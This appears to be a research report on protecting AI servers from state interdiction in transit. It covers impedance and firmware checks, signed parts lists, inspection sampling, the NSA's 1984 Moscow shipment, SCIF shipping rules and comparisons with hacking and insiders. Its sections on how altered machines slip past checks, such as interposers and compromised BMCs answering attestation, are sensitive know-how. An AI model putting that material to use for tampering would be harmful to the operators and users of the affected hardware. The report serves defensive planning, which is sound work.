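Genuine boards also vary between batches. A manufacturer may switch to an equivalent part from another supplier, or receive chips made several weeks apart. In the PYNQ-Z2 test, two genuine boards had main chips made in the 33rd week of 2020, and a third had one made in the 21st week. The third board's measurements differed more from those of the other two than one of those two differed from a board with a recycled chip. A buyer using a single threshold could have rejected a genuine board or accepted an altered one.

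The PC motherboards came from two legitimate production lines, one of which Zhu and colleagues treated as counterfeit for the experiment. The measurements correctly detected a different transistor, but a buyer with references from only one line might have suspected tampering. Among the Arduino Uno copies, two batches from one maker looked identical but had different impedance curves.

One solution is to collect references from every batch. Using three measurement points and four known boards from each of four groups, PDNPulse could reliably identify an Arduino Uno's group. Collecting references this way is practical for a board that costs a few dollars, but less so for a GPU rack. The buyer would also need references from each new batch before judging its first machines.

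In *Parasitic Circus*, Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tried to avoid the need for a physical reference. They designed a board, predicted its impedance curve from the design files, and compared the prediction with measurements. The layout had 242 components, but they started with a bare board and added up to nine capacitors in stages to imitate tampering.

Among several boards compared with one simulation, the board with the correct design always matched most closely, but sometimes only narrowly. In the test with three capacitors, the correct board had a distance of 30 from its simulation, while a board with one capacitor missing had a distance of 33. The missing capacitor belonged to a neighboring power network, which made its absence harder to detect. A single threshold for every design would fail, because the board with seven capacitors had a distance of 170 from its own simulation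 but only 60.2 from the simulation for five.

The simulation also depends on small electrical properties of each component that its supplier may not know precisely. Even the bare board resonated 17.2 megahertz away from the prediction, which the researchers attribute to impurities in the board material. A buyer would also need the design files, which makers of AI hardware have commercial reasons to keep secret.

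The best reference for an intercepted server may be a measurement of the same server taken before it left the factory. When Zhu and colleagues removed the main chips from their PYNQ-Z1 boards and soldered them back on, each board's distance from its own earlier measurement was between 2.7 and 11.4, far below the alarm threshold of 100. One board's curve can therefore change much less than curves differ between boards. If the maker measured every server and signed the result, differences between batches would no longer matter, but an implant already present at the factory would go unnoticed.

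### Comparing firmware

The same stability might let an interdictor remove a memory chip, rewrite it and solder it back without changing the board's impedance enough to raise an alarm. Zhu and colleagues leave the detection of such attacks to software checks.

To check firmware, an inspector reads it from the memory chip and calculates a hash, a short value that changes if any of the data changes. The hash should match the one the manufacturer gives for that version. This check works only if the manufacturer supplies a reliable hash. Some areas of memory hold settings that legitimately differ between machines, so the inspector must know which areas to compare.

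How the inspector reads the chip is just as important, because if the request goes through a compromised BMC, the BMC could send back a clean copy. An external reader connected directly to the chip avoids this, but someone has to open the server and repeat the reading for each chip that holds firmware. Even a clean reading would not rule out an interposer between the chip and the BMC.

Monitoring tools can also miss tampering if they treat a machine's first scan as normal. In the NIST demonstration described below, software from Eclypsium recorded a baseline when a device arrived and looked for later changes, so the baseline would include any changes made to the firmware in transit. The software also looked for unexpected or outdated versions, which could catch some tampering, but a comparison with the manufacturer's own record would be safer.

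### NIST's signed parts lists

*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022, NIST SP 1800-34) describes how a buyer can check laptops and servers against signed parts lists. NIST, the US standards agency, demonstrated these checks with Dell, HPE, Intel and other companies, and the NSA supplied software for checking some of the laptops.

After assembling a Dell PowerEdge R650 server, the factory records its components, and the BMC creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The BMC keeps the private key, which its root of trust protects. Dell then signs a certificate that ties the parts list to that server's keys, stores it in the BMC and checks it before shipping.

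When the server arrives, the buyer's administrator starts it with a separate operating system loaded over the network. Diamond and colleagues recommend doing this on a quarantine network, so that a compromised machine can't reach anything else. A Dell program retrieves the certificate and checks the signature. If someone has changed the list, the signature will be invalid.

The program then sends the BMC a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer. This prevents a different server from passing the check with a copied certificate. If the answer is wrong, the check fails before the program compares any components.

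If the answer is right, the program scans the server and compares what it finds with the signed list. It reports any listed part that someone has removed or swapped, and logs the expected and detected components. A server that passes goes into the buyer's inventory. After an authorized repair, a Dell technician can produce a new list for Dell to sign, so the replacement part doesn't cause a false alarm on every scan.

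HPE's version uses a trusted platform module, a separate security chip, to prove the server's identity. Intel let buyers download the signed record from its website using the machine's serial number. Dell's and HPE's checks can work offline, which is useful in data centers that restrict outside access.

Three Seagate hard drives signed reports about their own firmware. Each report included a new random number from the server, so an attacker could not reuse an old report. The team compared the reports with values Seagate had provided. Hard-drive firmware is worth checking because the NSA's 2008 catalogue included an implant for it.

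To imitate a swapped part in an Intel machine, Diamond and colleagues gave the checking program another computer's parts file. They also tried the wrong certificate and, in a separate test, changed the hardware of a virtual machine. The software detected the mismatch each time, but none of these tests used a physically altered board. Diamond and colleagues state that their work was not a "red-team exercise", in which testers try to defeat a system as a real attacker would.

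The demonstration used general-purpose servers, so it doesn't show how complete a signed list would be for a GPU rack. Diamond and colleagues expected future standards to let more components identify themselves securely and to add signed firmware values from manufacturers.

### How an altered machine can pass

A signed parts list covers only components that the scanning software can identify. An interposer beneath a memory module doesn't have to be one of them. The module could still report its usual model and serial number through the interposer, and every entry would match. Diamond and colleagues explicitly exclude protections that a buyer can't verify electronically, so visual inspection or X-rays would have to find what the list misses.

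An electrical measurement may reveal that interposer if the interposer affects the board's power network. A purely passive part, which needs no power and touches only signal lines, could escape detection. Zhu and colleagues think such parts can do little without disturbing the server, and knew of no documented attack that used one. An active implant could also escape detection by running on a battery or drawing power from data signals. But most ready-made batteries are more than 6 millimeters across, and drawing power from a signal may cause errors that ordinary tests would catch.

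Checking the parts list may not reveal a compromised component, because the buyer may be relying on that component to carry out the check. If an interdictor altered the code on a baseboard management controller (BMC), the BMC could still report its correct serial number, answer the challenge with its genuine key and list every other component accurately. The signature would be valid and every part would match, because the parts list identifies the BMC but does not describe everything it does.

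Attestation can narrow this gap by including a measurement of the firmware in the signed report. However, the Supermicro flaws and the TEE.fail attack showed that an attacker may be able to bypass a root of trust or forge a report, so a valid report is useful evidence but not enough on its own.

PA-Boot, a protocol that Zhang and colleagues proposed, has a similar problem. It checks a server's additional processors during secure boot and encrypts their communication with the first processor. In simulations, it detected replaced processors and interference with that communication, and added about 5% to Linux's startup time. But the protocol relies on the first processor being genuine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a BMC could verify this, but the buyer would still have to establish that the BMC was sound.

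Chips might eventually check their surroundings without relying on other components' reports. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a circuit for chiplets, which are small chips that share a package. The circuit sits in one chiplet and can detect tiny changes, including passive ones, in its neighbors and in the layer connecting them. However, the chip designer has to build in the circuit, and it needs a trusted earlier measurement for comparison.

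### How many machines to inspect

Thorough inspection takes so long that a developer with thousands of servers would probably check only a sample. Suppose *k* servers have been altered, the developer inspects a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the delivery, and an inspection of an altered server detects the alteration with probability *d*. The chance of finding any particular altered server is then *fd*, so in a large delivery the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − *fd*)ᵏ.

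If three servers in a delivery have been altered, inspecting 10% of the delivery gives a 27% chance of finding at least one, provided the inspection catches every altered server it examines. If it catches only half of them, the chance falls to 14%.

| Altered servers | Chance of finding one: 10% inspected, perfect inspection | Chance of finding one: 10% inspected, inspection works half the time | Share to inspect for a 95% chance, perfect inspection |
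|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 63% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | About 10% |

Inspecting a sample of the servers is likely to reveal widespread tampering but can easily miss a few carefully chosen targets. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three altered servers, the developer would have to inspect about 63% of the delivery, even with a method that always detects tampering. If the method had only a 50% chance of detecting each altered server, inspecting every server once would give an 87.5% chance of finding at least one.

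The calculation also assumes that the developer selects servers individually. If the developer inspects whole racks and all three altered servers are in one rack, a 10% sample of racks has only a 10% chance of including them. The selection must stay secret until the machines arrive, or an interdictor could alter only those that won't be inspected.

A faster test would let the developer check more machines, but false alarms would then become a problem. Suppose three of 10,000 servers have been altered, and a test finds all three but wrongly flags 1% of the unaltered ones. It would flag about 103 servers, of which 100 would be unaltered. A laboratory that could examine only one server a week would need nearly two years to check them all.

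*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* proposes a quick screening test between ordinary acceptance tests and laboratory analysis. The method learns how much power an unaltered chip uses during a standard task, then flags chips whose power use differs. The experiment used only microcontrollers, which are far simpler than a GPU server, but the same sequence could work with other tests. In the example above, if a second quick test also caught all three altered servers and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones, and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, about one genuine server would be flagged by both tests alongside the three altered ones.

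## How can a shipment be protected before it arrives?

Couriers can keep people away from a shipment, and seals and sensors can show whether someone has opened it. A buyer can also hide its identity so that an interdictor doesn't know which shipment to target. The best-documented public example of a protected shipment, from 1984, relied on government couriers, military aircraft and diplomatic status, most of which an AI developer doesn't have.

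### The NSA's shipment to Moscow

In May 1984 the NSA sent about 10 tons of clean equipment to the US embassy in Moscow to replace machines it suspected the KGB had bugged. The swap would have been pointless if the KGB had tampered with the new machines too. According to Maneki, staff spent two months preparing them in four trailers on the agency's grounds.

In the first trailer, technicians checked that each machine worked, because there would be no time for repairs in Moscow. In the second, they X-rayed every item, took it apart and recorded any anomalies. When a machine came back for a periodic check, engineers could compare it with the earlier record. The comparison could reveal an implant added on the journey or inside the embassy, even if the packaging showed no sign of tampering. Staff carried out unspecified "special procedures" in the third trailer and used the fourth for storage.

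The technicians also covered the components with a conformal coating, which would reveal an attempt to alter them. They sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviet Union could not copy, so nobody could open a bag and replace it with a new one.

The boxes then went into crates wrapped in burlap, which marked them as diplomatic cargo that Soviet customs officials could not legally inspect. The NSA also used microscopic markings on the staples in the burlap and the seals on the crates' straps, which an intruder was unlikely to reproduce correctly. The crates went into trailers with light sensors that recorded the date whenever someone opened the door. A broken seal would show only that someone had opened a crate, but the recorded date could help investigators work out who had the crate at the time.

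The Armed Forces Courier Service took the shipment to Dover Air Force Base in Delaware. The base's crane was broken and the flight was due to leave in three hours. The NSA did not want to store the equipment at Dover, so staff rented another crane. Two couriers with security clearances then accompanied the shipment on a military aircraft to Frankfurt.

The embassy had no room for 10 tons of equipment at once, so American staff guarded it in a warehouse in Germany, an allied country, and sent it on in stages with Lufthansa, as the State Department commonly did. The NSA avoided leaving the equipment at an American air base, even though it was worried about Soviet tampering.

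At the embassy, an NSA employee fitted alarms and sensors in the attic, where the equipment stayed overnight, and ran the wires down to the Marine guards. The team unpacked each new machine, carried it to its place and packed the old one in the same box. The Soviets could not open the crates, but after the first day they switched off the power to the embassy's elevator, officially for maintenance, so the Americans had to carry most of the equipment by hand.

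The timing also helped to disguise the operation. The embassy's outdoor hoist froze every winter, so large deliveries were normal in spring.

The NSA, judging its own work, concluded that to the best of its knowledge the Soviets had not interfered with any of the equipment on its way to Moscow or back. Four of the sixteen altered typewriters had been shipped only that January, so the KGB was still bugging American equipment at the time. That makes the result more impressive, but it doesn't show whether the KGB tried to tamper with this shipment, or which precaution would have stopped it.

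### From one shipment to a routine

The 1984 shipment was a special operation, and the NSA's communications security chief gave staff 100 days to complete the replacement. In 1988 the State Department made similar protection routine by building a facility to inspect and package all equipment for processing unencrypted text that it ships overseas. The department also keeps a list of preferred products. Maneki writes that many people believe the department now protects unclassified equipment sent abroad better than the rest of the US intelligence community does, although her source is an interview.

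A developer could set up a similar facility near the plant where its racks are assembled. Experienced staff would then inspect and package every rack in the same way. However, the host country could gain access to the facility.

NSA technicians invented holographic and prism labels that an adversary could not easily copy after removing them from a package. In 1989 the agency created a division for protective technologies, including a branch that taught people how to use them.

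An NSA chemist saw the need for training in 1984, when he visited the USS Mount Whitney. The ship's custodian of cryptographic keys was supposed to take one day's key at a time from a tamper-proof canister, but had removed them all at once. The custodian also praised the special plastic bags that had held the canister as great for storing fish bait.

The staff who receive AI servers would need similar training. They would need to know what an intact seal looks like before the servers arrive, because this is hard to learn on a construction site with hundreds of deliveries a day.

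### Rules for secure rooms abroad

US agencies have detailed rules for supplying a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secure area for handling especially sensitive intelligence. The rules appear in *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in March 2020 to accompany ICD 705, its directive on SCIFs. The transport rules cover construction materials, not computers, but they address the same problem, because someone could hide a device in a building part before it arrives.

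The rules may have changed since then. In 2021, NCSC, a US counterintelligence agency, updated its *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, revising a chapter on spaces for allied personnel. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, the lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) describe a much larger overhaul in 2025, which mainly concerned radio shielding and stray signals. They mention no change to the transport rules.

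ODNI divides materials into those that staff can inspect and those that they can't. Inspectable materials may travel by ordinary freight, but staff must check them before use and then keep them in secure storage. Non-inspectable materials must travel securely all the way to the site. Anything that a site has no approved means of inspecting counts as non-inspectable. This would probably include GPU servers at most data centers, because few could inspect one thoroughly enough to rule out an implant.

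Non-inspectable materials can travel securely in two ways. The first is under the control of an approved courier or escort 24 hours a day. The shipment counts as compromised if the escort loses physical custody or sight of it.

A shipment can also travel in a "trapped" container, which is unescorted but has technical safeguards that can detect tampering. It counts as compromised if there is evidence of tampering with the safeguards, or if the journey deviates too far from the approved plan. Staff may not use non-inspectable materials in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) if they even suspect a compromise.

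This rule would be expensive for AI hardware. If 5% of an order of 320 racks arrived with a suspicious seal or an unexplained delay, the developer would have to reject 16 racks, worth about $64 million. The developer might instead use them for less sensitive work, on a network with no access to model weights or important credentials.

ODNI also ranks carriers, with the US military first, American airlines and shipping lines second, and foreign ones last. On arrival, the materials go into a locked storage area controlled by Americans with security clearances. A shipping container can serve as the storage area if it is locked, alarmed and monitored inside a secure perimeter.

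The escort and "trapped container" rules apply in countries with a low threat rating as well as in hostile ones, so shipments to a friendly host state still need secure transport.

### Choosing at random

Staff may sometimes buy non-inspectable materials locally, though at US diplomatic posts only in exceptional cases. They must choose at random from the available suppliers, typically three or more, and take the goods from existing stock. They give the supplier no warning and don't mention a SCIF. ODNI also advises buyers not to keep returning to the same suppliers, because a hostile intelligence service could notice the pattern.

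Choosing a package unpredictably protects the buyer because an interdictor can't prepare a package for a particular buyer if nobody knows which one that buyer will choose. The purchase then has to go straight into secure transport, or the interdictor gets another chance to tamper with it.

When a SCIF is part of a larger building project, Americans with security clearances may pick some of the project's general materials at random for use in the SCIF. The limit is 25% in countries with a high or critical technical threat and 35% elsewhere, unless staff can inspect the items individually.

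The limits make it less likely that an altered item will end up in the SCIF. If 25% of the items are chosen at random to go there, a single altered item has a 25% chance of being among them. If someone has altered four items in a large shipment, the chance that at least one reaches the SCIF is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Random selection therefore protects much better against one implant than against several.

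A developer can rarely buy a GPU rack off the shelf, but it could buy some switches, network cards and spare parts that way. It could also wait until its racks are in secure storage and then randomly choose which ones will run its most valuable models.

### Tracked freight and unrelated addresses

Commercial shippers already use some of the same tools as the NSA did. The freight forwarder Dimerco uses photographs and tilt and shock indicators, but mainly to settle disputes about damage. A careful technician might open a crate without setting off either kind of indicator.

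Location tracking can reveal an unexpected detour, but not tampering during a planned stop in a warehouse. A light sensor placed inside the crate to record when it is opened would be more useful, provided someone checks the record before accepting the delivery.

Cisco tried to hide its customers' identities after the NSA photographs came out. In March 2015 John Stewart, its chief security and trust officer, told a conference in Melbourne that the company had shipped equipment to addresses unrelated to the customer. The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) describes these addresses as vacant and reports that Cisco would use false identities for its most sensitive customers. Cisco hoped that the NSA was choosing shipments by customer, in which case a false name might keep the agency from finding the equipment it wanted.

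Stewart acknowledged that this method has limits. In CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses*, he said that once Cisco hands a box to DHL or FedEx, "it's gone". He thought the risk was low for most customers but could never be eliminated. Neither report gives the number of shipments or any evidence that the method worked.

Shipping to an unrelated address hides only one clue to the buyer's identity. In the 2013 case involving a Chinese manufacturer, NSA analysts had studied in detail how the target bought its hardware, so they might have recognized its order from other information. Someone also has to carry the box from the unrelated address to the real customer, and it could be intercepted on the way.

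Concealing the customer's identity would be even less useful for a large AI order. Few companies buy hundreds of GPU racks at a time, and a new data center is hard to hide. The exporting country may require a permit and a check on the final user, and an importer can't lawfully give customs false information. A developer could use a logistics company as its importer to keep its name off some labels, but the authorities might still learn who the customer was.

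### Guidance for AI data centers

The most ambitious guidance for AI developers is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force. SL5, or Security Level 5, is meant to protect AI systems from the most capable states. The term comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND. The draft standard assumes attacks with budgets of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years.

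Thiergart and colleagues want developers to write security features into their contracts for AI chips, long before the chips exist. Suppliers would have to pass security requirements on to their subcontractors, and developers would use several suppliers where possible.

Before accepting a delivery, a developer would test a sample of the AI chips to check that the rest of the server can't read their protected memory, that attestation works and that they reject unsigned firmware. It would also physically inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. The chip tests would be valuable, but a genuine chip could pass all of them in a server with an implant elsewhere on the motherboard.

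The draft has no measures for couriers, freight or customs. It quotes a general NIST rule on tamper protection that lists delivery among the stages to cover, but the task force's guidance on that rule mentions only design, manufacturing and integration. The omission may not be deliberate, since the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves most hardware controls to SP 800-161, NIST's general guide to supply-chain risk.

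The rules inside the data center require two authorized people to be present at all times in the areas that hold the protected systems, but a rack bound for one of those areas could still spend a week in an airport warehouse with nobody from the developer present.

Other measures in the draft would limit the damage if an altered server got in. The protected network would have no outside connections, and hardware would cap the amount of data leaving the systems that hold the weights. Those systems would sit in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. These measures would make it very hard for a beacon to contact its operator, although an implant built for sabotage might not need that contact.

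In NIST's own draft on AI data centers, published in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson recognize the threat more directly, warning that states target servers, AI chips and network equipment to install backdoors, steal intellectual property or enable sabotage. They blame intense demand for creating a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain". However, in their introduction they leave the supply chain to a separate project. The hardware protections they recommend, such as roots of trust and confidential computing, help after a machine arrives but don't keep people away from it in transit.

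Both drafts warn about capable states, which could include allies, but neither explains what a developer should do if a friendly exporting or host state is likely to interdict the shipment. That state's customs service would be both a business partner and a potential threat. ODNI's rules are more useful here because they require secure transport even in low-threat countries.

### Could the 1984 method protect thousands of racks?

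A modern GPU rack weighs more than a ton, so the NSA's 10 tons would be fewer than ten racks today. Dimerco's order of 320 racks would weigh at least 32 times as much. If the work increased in proportion to weight, preparing that order would have taken the NSA's team more than five years.

Weight is only a rough guide to how much work an inspection takes. Racks from the same order are nearly identical, while the embassy had a mixture of machines whose diagrams often did not match the equipment. But a ton of GPU servers contains far more circuitry to inspect than a ton of teleprinters did.

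| Layer in 1984 | Use for thousands of racks | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays and disassembly | Practical only for a sample | Skilled staff and time |
| Coated components | Possible during assembly | The manufacturer |
| Special bags and marked seals | Cheap for every rack | Trained staff at both ends |
| Light sensors | Cheap for every crate | Someone to check the records |
| Couriers | Affordable on flights, harder in storage | Carriers, warehouses and customs |
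| Guarded storage | Possible on the developer's own site | Customs, until it releases the goods |
| Diplomatic status | Not available to a private developer | Governments |
| Hiding the operation's purpose | Unlikely for a large order | Export and import rules |

Seals and sensors are the easiest layers to copy. Even if they cost $1,000 per rack, they would add only 0.025% to the price of a $4 million rack. The manufacturer could also photograph every server and record its firmware before sealing the crate. These records would be less thorough than the NSA's X-rays, but the buyer could check each machine against them on arrival.

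Couriers could also be affordable, because one pair can watch all the racks on a flight. Suppose 320 racks travel ten to a flight, with two couriers on each of the 32 flights, and each courier costs $20,000 per trip. The total would be $1.28 million, or 0.1% of the value of the racks. Even if real prices were several times higher, the total could still be small compared with the value of the order.

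Shipments are harder to guard in storage than on flights. If a rack waits in a bonded warehouse for three months, the developer needs several guards working in shifts, and customs has to let them in. By ODNI's standard, an escorted shipment would count as compromised as soon as an official sent the escort away or took the rack out of sight.

Diplomatic status solved much of this problem in 1984 because the Soviet Union was not supposed to open the crates. A private developer would need an agreement with the host state to get that protection, ideally before committing to build the data center, when it would have the most bargaining power.

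The agreement could let the crates travel sealed to the data center and have customs open them there, with the developer's staff present. Many customs services already clear goods at trusted companies' own premises. But the host state would still decide which companies qualified, and could insist on examining a crate at the airport if it suspected smuggling.

The 1984 method also had the advantage that the sender was part of the exporting state's own government, so it didn't need protection from that government. No agreement with a host state could provide this advantage. A private developer might need such protection. If it bought its seals and hired its couriers in the exporting state, the authorities there might be able to order the courier company to cooperate in secret, or the seal maker to supply duplicates.

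## When would a state choose interdiction over hacking, insiders or a factory implant?

A state has most reason to choose interdiction when it can't reach a network over the internet, knows which shipment is going there and can get to the cargo unnoticed. Against a company with ordinary internet connections, hacking or recruiting an employee is usually easier. An agency can also combine methods, for example by hacking a freight company to find out when a server will travel.

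### How the four routes compare

No agency has published its costs or failure rates, so the comparisons in the table are rough.

| Route | Precision | Cost per target | Persistence | Risk of discovery | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote hacking | High, if the network is reachable | Low, because an agency can reuse its tools | Often ends when the target fixes the flaw or reinstalls its software | Traces in logs and traffic, but no physical object | None |
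| Insider | High | Months or years of recruitment or training | As long as the person keeps access | The person may confess or report the approach | At least one employee |
| Factory implant | Low for ordinary orders, higher for custom ones | Low per machine if many are altered | Up to the life of the machine | High if many altered machines are in circulation | Factory staff or the manufacturer |
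| Interdiction | High for the buyer, lower for the machine's final use | High, because a team has to handle each shipment | Up to the life of the machine | Few altered machines, but each is physical evidence | A carrier, warehouse or customs service, unless the agency can deceive them |

A state may be able to target a factory implant more precisely at an AI developer than at most buyers. A reader commenting on a 2018 post by Schneier pointed out that factory staff know who has placed a large or custom order, and that an attacker could alter only one board and use it to attack the other machines in a data center. An order for hundreds of GPU racks would be easy to recognize on a production line, but the attacker would still need help inside the factory.

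Interdiction may need less cooperation than it seems. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that thieves have taken equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars, partly by hacking accounts and faking GPS signals. The thefts show that outsiders can take control of a shipment without a government's powers, although interdiction is harder than theft because the goods must be returned on time and in perfect condition.

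The implant may not be the main expense. *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022), a set of slides, gives rough figures from Bunnie Huang, a hardware designer who studies tampering. Huang put one type of implant in the low tens of thousands of dollars and a more compact type in the mid hundreds of thousands. For comparison, $500,000 is an eighth of the price of a $4 million rack. According to the slides, the technology for making counterfeit chips has lowered these costs. The figures exclude the cost of the people who find the shipment, gain access to it and repack it.

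A state that already has the people needed for interdiction pays less for each additional operation, because agencies develop tools and skills once and use them many times. RAND (2024), in its study of how attackers might steal model weights, warns that an attack's full price can therefore be misleading.

### Reasons to choose interdiction

Interdiction can get an implant into a network with no internet connection, because the target's staff carry the altered machine inside and switch it on. According to The Intercept, a top-secret 2007 presentation described the NSA as using supply-chain operations to reach "isolated or complex networks". A 2012 page on the US intelligence wiki listed supply-chain attacks first among the threats to isolated computers.

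Interdiction also limits the tampering to machines the attacker has chosen. A weakness built into every unit of a popular router could end up in the attacker's own ministries and companies, where a rival might find and use it. An agency that alters one shipment avoids this problem and leaves far fewer tampered machines for researchers to examine.

A state can interdict equipment without the manufacturer knowing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that the companies that make, deliver and assemble the equipment may all be unaware of the tampering. If the manufacturer doesn't know, nobody there can refuse to help, demand a court order or tell a journalist, and the company can honestly deny involvement.

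These advantages help explain why NSA staff called interdiction some of their most productive work. But they were comparing it with their hacking unit's other operations, and the unit presumably chose targets that suited the method, so interdiction might not work as well against a typical company.

### Why spies usually have easier options

Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer, told The Intercept that an attacker can get into most organizations through weaknesses other than their supply chain. If an employee will open a malicious attachment, a spy agency has little reason to send technicians to a warehouse. A hacker who fails can also try again the next day, while an agency that fails to tamper with a shipment may have to wait months for another.

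An unknown software flaw can be expensive too. RAND uses $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop one in the Chrome browser. That is similar to Huang's figure for the more expensive type of implant, but the flaw could work against many targets until somebody fixes it, whereas an implant works only in the machine that contains it.

Schneier and Eva Galperin, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, are also skeptical, but their arguments were about factory implants. Schneier was responding to Bloomberg's story about Supermicro when he wrote that there were "easier, more effective, and less obvious ways" to put backdoors in networking equipment. Galperin's warning about risk concerned design and manufacturing, and The Intercept suggests that interdiction could be one of the less risky alternatives. In *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* (2019), Schneier treats the NSA's interception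 of routers bound for Syria as a real example of the danger.

Their point about evidence applies best to interdiction. Investigators can photograph an implant, take it apart and trace its components. They can also look for the same design elsewhere, as the NSA did after it found the first bugged typewriter. One discovery can therefore end several operations and show a rival how advanced the attacker's engineers are. Tony Sager, a former NSA official, told Krebs (2018) that an attacker able to plant something in a piece of technology also has to weigh the risks.

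Altered firmware reduces this danger, since there is no extra part to find and the owner may blame a remote hacker. But an agency that only wants altered firmware may be able to install it remotely, as the NSA could with several tools in its 2008 catalogue.

### The 2009 intelligence estimate

*National Intelligence Estimate 2009 Global Cyber Threat* (2009) contains excerpts from a classified assessment that represented the collective judgment of American intelligence agencies. The agencies called supply-chain operations "difficult and resource-intensive" but still expected adversaries to use them. According to The Intercept, they reasoned that extra security on classified American networks would push adversaries toward methods that take more resources. They had only moderate confidence that these methods would include tampering during manufacturing and the use of insiders.

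The estimate stated with high confidence that international supply chains would create more opportunities for "persistent, stealthy subversions". It named foreign intelligence and military services as the most likely attackers, but did not rule out terrorists, criminals or companies spying on competitors. It described China as already using insiders, close physical access and remote hacking, and probably supply-chain operations. A capable state could apparently use all of these methods and choose among them for each target.

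The agencies judged these operations difficult but admitted that they couldn't reliably detect them, so the judgment can't have come from a good count of foreign attempts. It may have been based more on general reasoning or American experience, and it is now 17 years old. Still, it is consistent with the NSA's enthusiasm a year later, because an operation can be expensive and also produce intelligence that nothing else could.

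### RAND's feasibility ratings

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then rated 38 methods of attack for five levels of attacker. The lowest level is an amateur with $1,000 and a few days. An ordinary operation by a leading state has about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. The most capable states can each run more than 100 of these a year. The draft SL5 standard assumes a top-priority operation with a billion-dollar budget.

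Each score from 1 to 5 covers a 20-point range in the probability that one operation would succeed, so 1 means up to 20% and 5 means more than 80%. The table gives RAND's scores for the methods closest to the four routes.

| Method | Amateur | Professional hacker | Crime syndicate or insider | Ordinary state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with services and equipment the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
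| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Digital access to an isolated network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The top row covers software and services as well as hardware, and RAND's examples include the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached many organizations through one software supplier. A state could get the score of 5 without intercepting any shipments, so the row doesn't show that interdiction is as feasible for a state as hacking.

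RAND also assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A score of 5 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of stealing a model. The experts disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks, and more about those by states than about those by weaker attackers.

The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, and draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. The experts rated software supply-chain attacks as feasible for nearly every attacker, because AI developers depend on open-source code that strangers can tamper with. They rated hardware attacks as much harder for the two weakest levels of attacker, because these attacks require physical access, relationships with manufacturers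 or a lasting presence on the ground. States have all of these, so the finding mostly makes weaker attackers less likely interdictors.

The experts worried most about people. An insight may be short enough to explain in a conversation, so a spy could get it from a researcher at a conference without stealing a file. A slow implant could also send out something that small, though it might need years to send out model weights. But the implant is unnecessary if a researcher will talk. The report's example of interdiction is the NSA's Syrian operation, so it adds no new case.

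### Cheaper hacking and better-isolated clusters

AI has made remote hacking easier, which makes interdiction less attractive against any network that hackers can reach. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to help attackers with few resources especially. Nevo, who also worked on both RAND reports, warns that attackers can adopt new tools quickly, while defenders have to test and approve them. States already had skilled hackers, so they may gain less than criminals, but AI lets them attack more targets with the same staff.

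Better isolation has the opposite effect. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), RAND's highest security level involves keeping weights on an isolated network and strictly vetting every hardware component that handles them. An isolated network needs this vetting because new equipment is one of the few things that still has to enter it from outside. Developers may isolate their networks long before they can vet their hardware properly, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that securing hardware supply chains would take years.

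Isolation also makes an implant less useful, since it can't easily contact its operator. The implant could still wait for an accidental connection. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated had about 300 unintended communications a year.

Suppose a hacking campaign costs $1 million and succeeds 60% of the time, while an interdiction costs $3 million and succeeds 30% of the time. With these invented figures, each success costs about $1.7 million for hacking and $10 million for interdiction. If isolation cuts hacking's success rate to 5%, its cost per success rises to $20 million, and interdiction becomes cheaper if its own rate stays at 30%. But if isolation also halves interdiction's rate to 15%, both cost $20 million per success. Isolation therefore favors interdiction only if it hinders hackers much more than it hinders the implant.

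Malware can also get into an isolated network on USB devices. RAND cites a report by the security company ESET on 17 malware families that did this over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. An insider could carry a USB drive into the building and take data out on it, which an implant cannot do.

Few AI systems are isolated enough yet to make interdiction worthwhile. A company that sells access to a model has to keep it online, so it can't completely isolate the servers that run it. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top state's high-priority operation. Many attackers can probably still get in over the network. Training clusters and facilities for government work are more likely to be isolated, so interdiction is more likely to be worthwhile there.

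### A friendly host state

A friendly host state can easily get to the cargo because its customs service already controls it. But it can also obtain a developer's secrets by recruiting local employees, pressuring the companies that run the building or searching an engineer's belongings at the airport.

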